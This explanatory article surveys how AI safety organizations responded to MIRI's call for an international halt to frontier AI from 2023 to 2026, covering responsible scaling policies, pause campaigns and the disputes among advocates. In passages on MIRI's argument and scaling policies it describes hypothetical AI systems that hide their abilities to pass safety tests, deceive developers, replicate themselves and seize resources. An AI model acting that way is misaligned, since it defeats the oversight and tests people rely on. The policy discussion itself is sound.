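# How AI safety organizations responded to MIRI's call for an international halt to frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

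## What MIRI asks governments to do, and how it came to ask

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for more than two decades. For most of that time its staff worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and they helped to found the field. Since 2023 MIRI's top priority has been persuading governments to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and their successors. The halt would be worldwide, enforced, and without a fixed end date. Many other organizations share MIRI's fear that AI could cause human extinction. Some endorsed the demand, some kept their distance from it, and others proposed that developers stop only under stated conditions.

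### Why MIRI expects extinction

MIRI is concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem* (2024), an online essay by MIRI, explains its argument in detail, starting from the claim that human ability is not a ceiling on AI progress. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. In Go, AI stopped losing to human professionals within a year of first beating one.

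MIRI expects AI systems that are good at long, complicated tasks to develop persistent goals of their own, because such tasks reward a general ability to get around obstacles. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals. Training produces a network of trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers why the system does what it does. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with a goal its developers did not intend would take control of the resources that humans need to live. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* explains that this requires only competence in pursuing the goal, not a human-style wish to dominate.

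On its blog in May 2026, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe the "most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, goes further and gives a timeframe. He puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

Critics have objected more to MIRI's confidence than to its concern about extinction. One reader, replying to a strategy document that MIRI published in 2024, put the chance of extinction this century below 20 percent and estimated that several people at MIRI would put it above 80. The reader mainly complained that MIRI makes few predictions about what will happen before the disaster, so nobody can check its theory in time. A defender answered that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the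 weather two months ahead. The reader agreed, but replied that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit can say where it will appear on the way. This is a fair argument against near-certainty, but a much weaker one for thinking the risk is small.

How much the estimated risk of extinction matters depends on what one is deciding. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, discussed below, used air travel as an example. If a safe flight has a value of +10 and a fatal one −1,000, flying is worthwhile only if 10x − 1,000(1 − x) is above zero, where x is the chance of survival. That requires a chance of survival above about 99 percent. On those values, a 1 percent risk of extinction would be enough to justify slowing AI down, so a person can favor caution without sharing MIRI's pessimism. The calculation does not show which kind of caution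 to choose or how much to give up for it.

MIRI's pessimism leads it to consider measures short of a worldwide halt inadequate. It believes a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so a law in one country would protect nobody while other countries continue. It also expects a dangerous system to hide its abilities until it can win, so a rule that waits for warning signs would fail. MIRI doesn't put its hope in a crash program of safety research either, because it doubts that the people running one could tell a correct solution from a mistaken one. Each of these measures might reduce other harms from AI, but MIRI thinks they help against extinction only to the extent that they buy enough time or make a worldwide halt easier to reach.

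### From research to a moratorium

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It tried several research programs, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the latest, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

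The mood was at its lowest in April 2022. In a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He was also dismissive of political solutions. In the comments, he suggested that people who hoped for them should first win a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that give viruses or other organisms new abilities), which he thought would be far easier.

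Less than a year later, Yudkowsky made a political demand himself. On March 29, 2023, TIME published his essay responding to an open letter released the same day. The letter's signers wanted AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and the signers asked for too little. He argued that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. They would also have to succeed on the first critical attempt, he wrote, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He added that nobody could calculate in advance when a system would become dangerous, so a laboratory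 might cross that threshold without noticing.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of specialized chips on which companies train AI, and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient.

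The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the allies should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Two days later he clarified that he meant a conventional strike, not a nuclear one, and that the allies should carry it out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this well in advance to prevent miscalculation. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to enforce a treaty against a country that had not signed it, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

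People already worried about AI disagreed at once about whether the essay helped. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that funds much work on AI risk, they argued at length under the post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One commenter expected the essay to damage the field's credibility with possible allies who cared about alignment but also hoped to do good with AI. Another had shown it to four friends outside the field, too few to prove much. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but, given what experts believed, favored slowing down drastically; the second favored safeguards and found the essay overwrought. A third commenter argued that accepting a much greater risk of nuclear war is worthwhile to someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 percent but insane to someone who puts it below 20 percent. A participant objected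 to the Israeli precedent because in 1981 a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one, an easier case than attacking another nuclear power.

The essay reached an audience that MIRI's technical papers never had. According to Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum on AI risk. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking each guest for the probability of doomsday.

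Bourgon set out the change of course in a strategy update in January 2024. MIRI's first objective was now policy work to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communications, as a means to the first. Its third was research, which continued at a lower priority and included work in support of the other two. Bourgon's colleagues had changed their minds because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the subject more seriously than expected. Bourgon still thought such policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other known plan even less likely to. Yudkowsky later made the same point, writing "There is just nothing else left" in reply to a reader who had traced his change of position.

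One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's real strength and that solid technical evidence aimed at government advisers and decision makers in the companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### The reasoning behind the blunt message

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. It is the clearest account of why the institute asks for so much, and most of the later disputes with other organizations stem from something in it.

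Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and Duleba expects this process to weaken most laws meant to prevent extinction until they can no longer do so. In her view, lawmakers will hold out for a strong enough law, and enforce it, only if they believe that the technology will kill everyone, including their own children, so campaigners have to tell them exactly that. A milder message might win a weaker law, but on MIRI's view of the danger, a weaker law would not prevent extinction.

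People had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of policies a person can propose publicly without being dismissed as extreme), and save up credibility. She declined, writing that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it. She accepted that some people would discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but bet that a reputation for candor would be worth more later. She also thought public discussion of MIRI's measures would be useful even if they were unpopular.

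One of her reasons was that, as she saw it, many other organizations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but expressed a watered-down version of their views in public. She gave no names or numbers, so readers cannot check this. If she was right, MIRI and the more moderate organizations differed mainly over tactics, and political change might bring them together. Otherwise, MIRI was mistaking a real disagreement about the size of the danger, or about what would reduce it, for timidity.

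A year earlier, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay had asked whether an inferior step that the world will take is better than a superior one that it never takes, especially if the first step makes the next one easier. MIRI's own program partly answers this objection. Alongside a halt, MIRI makes a smaller request for what it calls the off-switch, the legal and technical machinery that would let governments stop AI development if they later decide to. In its briefing, MIRI proposes that governments identify the companies and other actors involved, track the relevant hardware, require advanced AI work to take place in a limited number of monitored and secured locations, and settle beforehand who has the authority to order a stop and by what procedure.

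MIRI hopes the off-switch will win wider support than a ban, because it would also help with lesser AI accidents. A government can build it without first accepting that extinction is likely. The off-switch is therefore the part of MIRI's program where its case for bluntness matters least and where cooperation with more cautious groups looks easiest. But as MIRI itself points out, an off-switch saves nobody unless governments use it in time, so building one only postpones the argument about the larger danger.

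### A halt and two kinds of pause

MIRI has called its demand a shutdown, a moratorium, a ban, a halt and a pause. The proposals people have made under these names differ in three ways that matter more than the choice of name.

A halt is an enforced international stop to development toward superintelligence. It has no fixed end date and would last until developers can proceed safely. MIRI's governance team proposed one in a draft treaty published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI.

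Under a conditional pause, a developer stops only if a system shows specified dangerous abilities or if specified safeguards are missing. Some companies have published conditions like these in responsible scaling policies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a looser condition in November 2026. He called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

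In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors something close to this as a first step. In his reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

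Under a conditional pause, work continues until somebody finds a reason to stop, whereas under a halt it stays stopped until somebody shows that it is safe to resume. MIRI wants work to resume eventually, though the halt could last for decades. Duleba wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and Bourgon's update tied the end of the halt to a drastic change in human understanding and to security against malicious or careless users. Neither named a test for whether the condition had been met, and Bourgon admitted that regulators might struggle to recognize when it had. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather see people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

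MIRI's recent wording is plainer than Duleba's and no less demanding. On its home page in August 2026, MIRI called for a globally coordinated and enforced moratorium on superintelligence, "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". On its page for volunteers, it now describes humanity's best chance as "an urgent, international pause on frontier AI development". A pause on frontier development is broader than a moratorium on superintelligence, since it would also stop work on the next ordinary model. That fits Yudkowsky's point about invisible thresholds, which is that if nobody knows which training run will be fatal, the stop has to come well before it.

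Its methods have changed more. In 2024 Duleba ruled out spending on protests and grass-roots campaigns and left them to others. The volunteers' page now invites readers to press their representatives for a pause and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge. In between, Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a giveaway of a thousand copies. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* reports that MIRI also placed an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt.

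Four kinds of organization have had to decide what to make of all this:

- Campaign groups organize the public behind a pause. The best known are PauseAI, which is international, and PauseAI US, a separate American group with its own leaders.
- Philanthropic funders decide which of these efforts can pay their staff. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest in AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends donations that come mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn.
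- Policy institutes draft and assess measures that governments might adopt.
- Safety staff at the frontier companies work on the systems that MIRI wants to stop. In July 2026 employees of those companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

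## 2023: The first division, between stopping now and stopping when conditions are met

The open letter that Yudkowsky refused to sign, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. More than 31,000 people signed it. They asked laboratories to pause voluntarily for six months, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit them. Systems built under the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers did not want to stop AI research in general, and hoped that laboratories would work on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

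Yudkowsky's demand in TIME was broader as well as longer than the six-month pause. He wanted governments to shut down existing clusters of AI chips, whereas the pause letter's signers only wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This reflected a disagreement about alignment. A six-month pause makes sense if experts can work out adequate protocols in roughly that time, or if even a short delay lets regulators catch up. Yudkowsky thought the technical work could take thirty years, so he expected six months to make little difference to the problem.

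A defender of the letter later argued that the pause's length mattered less than the condition for ending it, which was that someone had shown the risk was gone. The text partly supports this, since the signers wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident they could manage the risks. Read this way, the letter is much closer to the halt MIRI called for.

The laboratories did not pause. By autumn, people who worried about AI were arguing about conditional pauses instead.

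### How a responsible scaling policy works

A company commits to a conditional pause by publishing a responsible scaling policy. The fullest early description of these policies is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's staff credited much of the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

The company names the abilities that its present safeguards could not handle, tests its models for early signs of them, and lists the safeguards each would require. If a model acquires one of these abilities before the required safeguards are ready, the company stops developing more capable models until those safeguards are in place. Outsiders should be able to check that the company does this, and it should not change the rules hastily or in secret.

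METR thought that if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. A developer that could not prevent such misuse would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. One that could not protect the weights would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. METR's other example was a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. For abilities that could lead to extinction, METR thought that adequate safeguards might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, and that a policy might then commit the company to an indefinite pause. Such a pause would look much like MIRI's halt, except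 that it would bind only one company.

A company's promise to stop might not bind even that company. METR worried that cautious developers would stop while reckless ones raced ahead, so it suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. METR was open about the problem, but the clause weakens the promise most when competition is most intense.

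By mid-October 2023 only Anthropic had published a policy. It sorts models into safety levels. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for autonomous replication. By then the company must have security good enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic had not yet settled the tests and safeguards for level 4, but it promised to publish them, with its board's approval, before scaling past level 3.

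Critics thought this left out the important part. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) called the policy an "IOU" on the most important questions. Another critic argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so nothing a model did would ever force the company to stop. A defender replied that the order was binding, because if the model came before the security measures, the company would have to wait for them. He agreed that this was a fairly weak commitment as pauses go.

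Responsible scaling policies could work even if alignment is hard, but they require tests that detect a dangerous ability before it harms anyone. METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new. MIRI rejects the whole approach over its reliance on these tests, because it expects a dangerous system to hide what it can do.

### Why people who feared extinction preferred conditions

Some of the main advocates of conditional pauses were nearly as alarmed as MIRI. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built advanced AI soon and on the current path. He worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in his own name. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

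He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more powerful models, the chips most useful for training them, and research into better algorithms. The pause would end when somebody could show how to go a little further with negligible risk, and then begin again. The world might spend decades stopping and starting. His ideal was close to MIRI's demand.

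Karnofsky hesitated because he doubted that governments would enact a full pause. He worried that campaigners who asked for one might get a partial pause, in which a few countries stopped and researchers moved elsewhere, or in which the law restricted large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. When such a pause ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. He tentatively thought that an American law against training runs larger than the current ones, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not yet joined. He also thought, again tentatively, that a pause by executive order would be bad if it did nothing about hardware and the next president was likely to cancel it.

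Karnofsky thought a responsible scaling policy was a better basis for a coalition. Some people think the danger is far-fetched, and others think companies will learn to manage it or that it matters less than staying ahead of rival countries. None of them would support an immediate pause, but they could all agree that a company should stop if its model shows certain abilities. Once they had agreed on that, campaigners could argue for stricter conditions. His argument assumes there is enough time to tighten the rules by trial and error. It doesn't require optimism about alignment, which he thought might take decades.

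One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, so Karnofsky was mistaking insiders' opinion for the public's. Another doubted that the public would still support a pause if it meant banning hardware, which might effectively dismantle companies like the chip designer Nvidia. A third, who largely shared Karnofsky's views on the danger, wondered how much his financial interests explained his preference for scaling policies. The disclosure can't settle that question, but his motives don't determine whether his argument about coalitions is right.

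Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had helped draft its scaling policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, welcomed campaigns for a pause but complained that they had no concrete policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and can ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. Without such a condition, he argued, they are asking for a permanent stop, which he found understandable but not yet realistic. He thought even a full stop would most likely come through a scaling policy with thresholds that nobody could meet.

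His other reasons were political. Companies give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones, so they will promise to restrain models that do not yet exist. Voluntary commitments often become law, because a government can easily see what to do when most companies follow a standard and a few ignore it. He also expected early successes to make later ones easier, just as American presidents gain influence by getting laws through Congress.

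Hubinger was more explicit than Karnofsky about the technical side. He thought careful engineers could reliably test what a model could do if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether it would try. Tests of ability would therefore be enough while models were too weak to take over. Beyond that point, a developer would have to understand its model's internals well enough to rule out deception before building anything more capable. So Hubinger's plan could work even if alignment is very hard, but it fails if the tests of ability miss the point at which takeover becomes possible, or if nobody enforces the rule.

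In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum debate on pausing AI, one contributor made the technical case for pausing only once certain conditions were met. They argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and might last longer because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. It would also be easier to introduce, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. The contributor granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to cheat, and that a conditional one might come too late. To address the risk of delay, they suggested setting the threshold low, for example by stopping as soon as a model passed ten of ARC Evals' tasks.

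The same contributor tentatively thought that a permanent worldwide ban might be the best outcome, since a world capable of that much cooperation could solve many other problems, but set the idea aside as unrealistic. They rejected the premise that smarter-than-human AI built in the near future would almost surely kill everyone no matter who built it. This matters because time with stronger models is valuable if researchers can learn from them safely and apply the lessons to their successors. MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2023) argued in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that they would not have that chance, because people have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and will have very little time to find out once it exists. He therefore wanted a long pause, negotiated between countries.

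### Whether a pause would backfire or never end

Others thought a pause would make things worse. Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that engineers make complex systems safe by trying them, watching them fail and correcting them. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study. In her view, their theories, including MIRI's, had achieved very little and perhaps misled people.

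Her other main worry was that hardware would keep improving during a pause. The computing power that a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, if a pause did not restrict chips, AI systems would be 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all the added computing power at once when the pause ended, and abilities would jump, which Belrose considered the most dangerous way for them to improve. By then, the least careful researchers would have moved to countries that had not paused.

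Belrose also opposed a successful global pause, because she feared that any body strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. In the comments she put the chance of that at roughly 30 to 40 percent if the pause worked, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. On those estimates, a pause would add far more risk than it could remove. But someone who accepted her estimate for tyranny and put the risk from AI at 80 percent could still favor a pause if it removed most of that risk. Her conclusion therefore depends more on her optimism about alignment than on her arguments about hardware or politics, although the hardware problem would trouble a pessimist too.

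A critic objected that hardly anyone wanted the pause Belrose described, in which some countries stop for a while and then lift all limits together. He said the actual proposals treated a pause as a step toward international rules, and added that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been fairly effective without producing a world government. Belrose replied that calling a pause a step toward a global agreement does not make the agreement happen, and that one has to consider what the pause would do without it.

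Another contributor feared that a pause would last too long. They estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. In 2011, Germany closed some of its nuclear plants for what was meant to be three months, but the closure became part of a permanent withdrawal from nuclear power. The contributor argued that an AI pause could also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe.

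Such a ban would also become steadily harder to enforce. The contributor estimated that somebody might eventually train a human-level system with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around a million dollars in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban on producing hardware made computing eleven times as expensive, about a decade of such progress would cancel the increase. Algorithms were improving even faster, and governments could stop that only by policing what researchers tell one another. The contributor argued that only something like a global police state could eventually keep the ban going. Another participant replied that governments could forbid the research and the better chips as well, which seemed far easier than building a police state.

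The harm of enforcing a long pause is an objection to MIRI's plan, but the length alone is not, because MIRI openly wants a halt that could last for decades. The contributor's objection to enforcement rested largely on their view of alignment. They thought that GPT-4 already understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult and that later systems might well turn out kinder than most people. They would have accepted harsh measures to prevent a clearly imminent catastrophe, but saw no strong evidence of one.

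### The charge of lying

Karnofsky, Hubinger and Christiano all thought that the world would be safer if AI progress stopped, and all spent their effort on something else. On October 24, 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the leaders of Conjecture, an AI company that opposed further scaling, attacked people in this position. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) described an argument they had heard from many people in AI safety: it would be great if AI progress stopped, but that will not happen, so one should ask for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, on the grounds that it predictably leads others to believe something false.

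Leahy and Alfour also thought that this approach was self-defeating. When they asked politicians and investors to support a stop, the reply was that most of the safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to continue. Every expert who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all progress toward human-level AI would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. This estimate is much lower than MIRI's. Their argument assumes only that alignment is uncertain enough to make continuing indefensible, not that it is nearly impossible.

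Part of their complaint was about how people described scaling policies. ARC Evals had presented them as "a pragmatic middle ground" between those who wanted moratoriums and those who thought it too early to worry. Earlier that month, Amodei had similarly described building as fast as possible and stopping as opposite extremes on a podcast. He said that stopping made little sense to him, although he had some sympathy with the fear behind it. On this spectrum, a moratorium is the opposite error to recklessness, whereas someone who agrees with Karnofsky about the ideal policy would see a moratorium as the right answer and a scaling policy as a concession.

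ARC Evals largely accepted its critics' objections to the wording of its post. The first version is still on the Effective Altruism Forum as *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. By October 26, its staff had replaced the phrase "middle ground" with a claim of "broad appeal". They had also added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that they did not intend scaling policies to replace regulation. In a footnote, they explained that some readers had worried ARC Evals would seem to be calling conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, even one that could be achieved "globally and reliably".

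Leahy and Alfour had singled out Christiano, accusing him of "the loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views and linked to a post he had written the week before. In that post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that a lasting global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he thought such a pause would be costly and hard to achieve, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He estimated that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He conceded that a company that imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction on everyone could hardly call itself responsible.

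Christiano's tenfold estimate assumes that clear signs of danger will probably appear before a catastrophe, and that developers can then either manage the danger or stop. A reader who replied to his post found the figure wild, because so much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. The policies might prevent most disasters if alignment is moderately hard, but if it is extremely hard, they help only by bringing about a long stop.

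Other replies disputed that there was a hidden consensus. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher with friends in many of the groups under attack, wrote that people at these organizations often believed well-enforced scaling rules could bring the risk below 10 percent, so they could not honestly sign Leahy and Alfour's draft announcement. He also doubted that pausing training alone would be useful, and wrote that a sufficient pause would mean asking the main chip companies to mostly shut down. Hubinger wrote that he would press a button that stopped progress toward human-level AI for fifty years, but saw no need for everyone to say so in public. As a comparison, he argued that climate scientists helped their cause by explaining the danger and hurt it when they came under pressure to endorse ending economic growth.

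On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared the advocates of scaling policies to someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaigns for $15, which is dishonest only if the campaigner misstates the preference when asked. This seems right, and it clears Karnofsky and Christiano, who had both stated their preferences by the end of October, but it doesn't clear everyone. Eli Tyre, who had recently interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, thought that many of them said only true things but left out beliefs that sounded too extreme, for instance by arguing for regulation on the grounds of biological weapons when they were also worried about an AI takeover. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a conversation about the dispute, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that such omissions made it harder for others to be honest. But she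 rejected the words "lying" and "cowardice", and had grown more sympathetic to people working with government since moving. The following year, Duleba made much the same complaint on MIRI's behalf, in milder terms.

### Whether a conditional pause is an improvement

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky disagreed with people who opposed scaling policies because governments might mistake them for a sufficient response. He wrote that anyone who thinks a conditional pause is better than nothing would be "actively fighting improvements on the status quo" by resisting it. He thought the risk of confusion was small. If the public wanted strict regulation, governments would treat the companies' own rules as a minimum, and if it didn't, those rules would still be better than none.

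One critic argued that policies of stopping when conditions are met were no improvement if people confused them with safety. In the critic's view, a company has more reason to pass its tests than to be safe, and since nobody understands alignment well enough to write the right tests, its models may come to look safer than they are. The critic also objected to describing the policies as a compromise, arguing that you do not negotiate with someone who wants to kill you over how many limbs you will give up. Karnofsky replied that being a compromise counts in a proposal's favor, other things being equal, because it can unite more people, but that this does not settle the matter.

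Much of this disagreement also depends on how hard alignment is. If the tests are likely to catch a dangerous model, requiring companies to run them and act on the results saves lives, and it would be perverse to oppose the requirement. MIRI expects the most dangerous model to pass. If so, the requirement prevents smaller disasters at best, and it does harm if it persuades governments that they need do nothing more.

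Karnofsky's argument also depends on companies and governments doing their part. At the start of 2025, a reader returned to Hubinger's post and found the plan less promising than it had looked. More than a year after publishing its policy, Anthropic had still not added its requirements for level 4. The reader saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt good policies in the time available, or to get durable American regulation to enforce them. Hubinger pointed out that government enforcement had always been the second step of his plan. The reader agreed but thought the post's title was misleading, because a scaling policy might be a pause done right if international regulation imposed it, but not while companies adopted it voluntarily.

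## 2023 to 2025: The groups that campaign for a pause, and how their demands compare with MIRI's

While Karnofsky, Hubinger and others wanted companies to stop under stated conditions, four new groups began campaigning for governments to stop the companies outright. The groups' demands resemble MIRI's, but their methods vary, from meeting privately with lawmakers to blocking a company's doors.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

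Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold because of the danger from AI and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the name to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later its volunteers protested in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul, and by September 2025 the group had more than 600 members.

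In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks all UN members to sign a treaty creating an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programs. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would still be allowed.

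PauseAI also answers Belrose's objection that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause. It expects that someone could eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, so it suggests that governments consider limiting advances in chips and the publication of more efficient training methods. These limits would reduce the jump in abilities that Belrose feared at the end of a pause, but they would also require the control over research that other critics feared.

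Most of PauseAI's campaigns have had smaller aims. At its biggest protest, in June 2025, volunteers accused Google DeepMind of breaking voluntary safety commitments. Sixty British politicians signed a letter making the same complaint. In the United States, volunteers asked senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to credit any one group. In December 2025 PauseAI called a protest to demand that ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips, sell only to customers who committed to a moratorium on superintelligence.

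PauseAI US has its own leaders and approach, as da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI point out. Its director, Holly Elmore, is an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She turned to AI in April 2023, when polls after the pause letter showed strong public support for regulation, although people in AI safety had always told her the public would not understand the issue.

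About 25 people came to Holly Elmore's first protest, outside Meta's San Francisco office. Journalists took more interest in it than in her second, which was about a government summit, and she concluded that people follow a dispute more easily when one side is a company. In early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she called for a global, indefinite pause on AI more advanced than what already existed.

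Elmore rejected the idea of waiting for the best moment to pause. She argued that if people knew at what point AI would become too dangerous, they would already have solved much of the safety problem, and that governments move too slowly for campaigners to ask at the last minute. She agreed that a pause would be easier to win after a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster that alarms the public. But she thought a warning shot might not happen, and that campaigners would need an organization already in place to make use of one.

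Elmore also said that many people at organizations thought to oppose her did not disagree with her in private, but worried that confronting AI companies would hurt other groups that needed good relations with those companies. Duleba had a similar impression of her colleagues in the field, but neither of them named anyone.

### ControlAI

ControlAI, founded and directed by Andrea Miotti, focuses on lawmakers. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, the company whose leaders had accused others in AI safety of lying about their views. One of those leaders, Connor Leahy, now directs ControlAI's work in the United States.

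ControlAI published its plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. The plan has three phases:

- **Safety.** Countries pass laws that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape their environments, and they license large models.
- **Stability.** International institutions keep the restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states.
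- **Flourishing.** Scientists learn enough about intelligence to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

One reader thought the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that it would cover only systems produced by mathematical optimization, not handwritten code. Those systems include nearly all useful modern AI, such as ChatGPT, so the concession was small. Another critic doubted that the plan would work in China, where regulators have little independence from political leaders and local officials often protect local companies. The critic suggested relying on outside inspections instead, as China's civil nuclear industry does.

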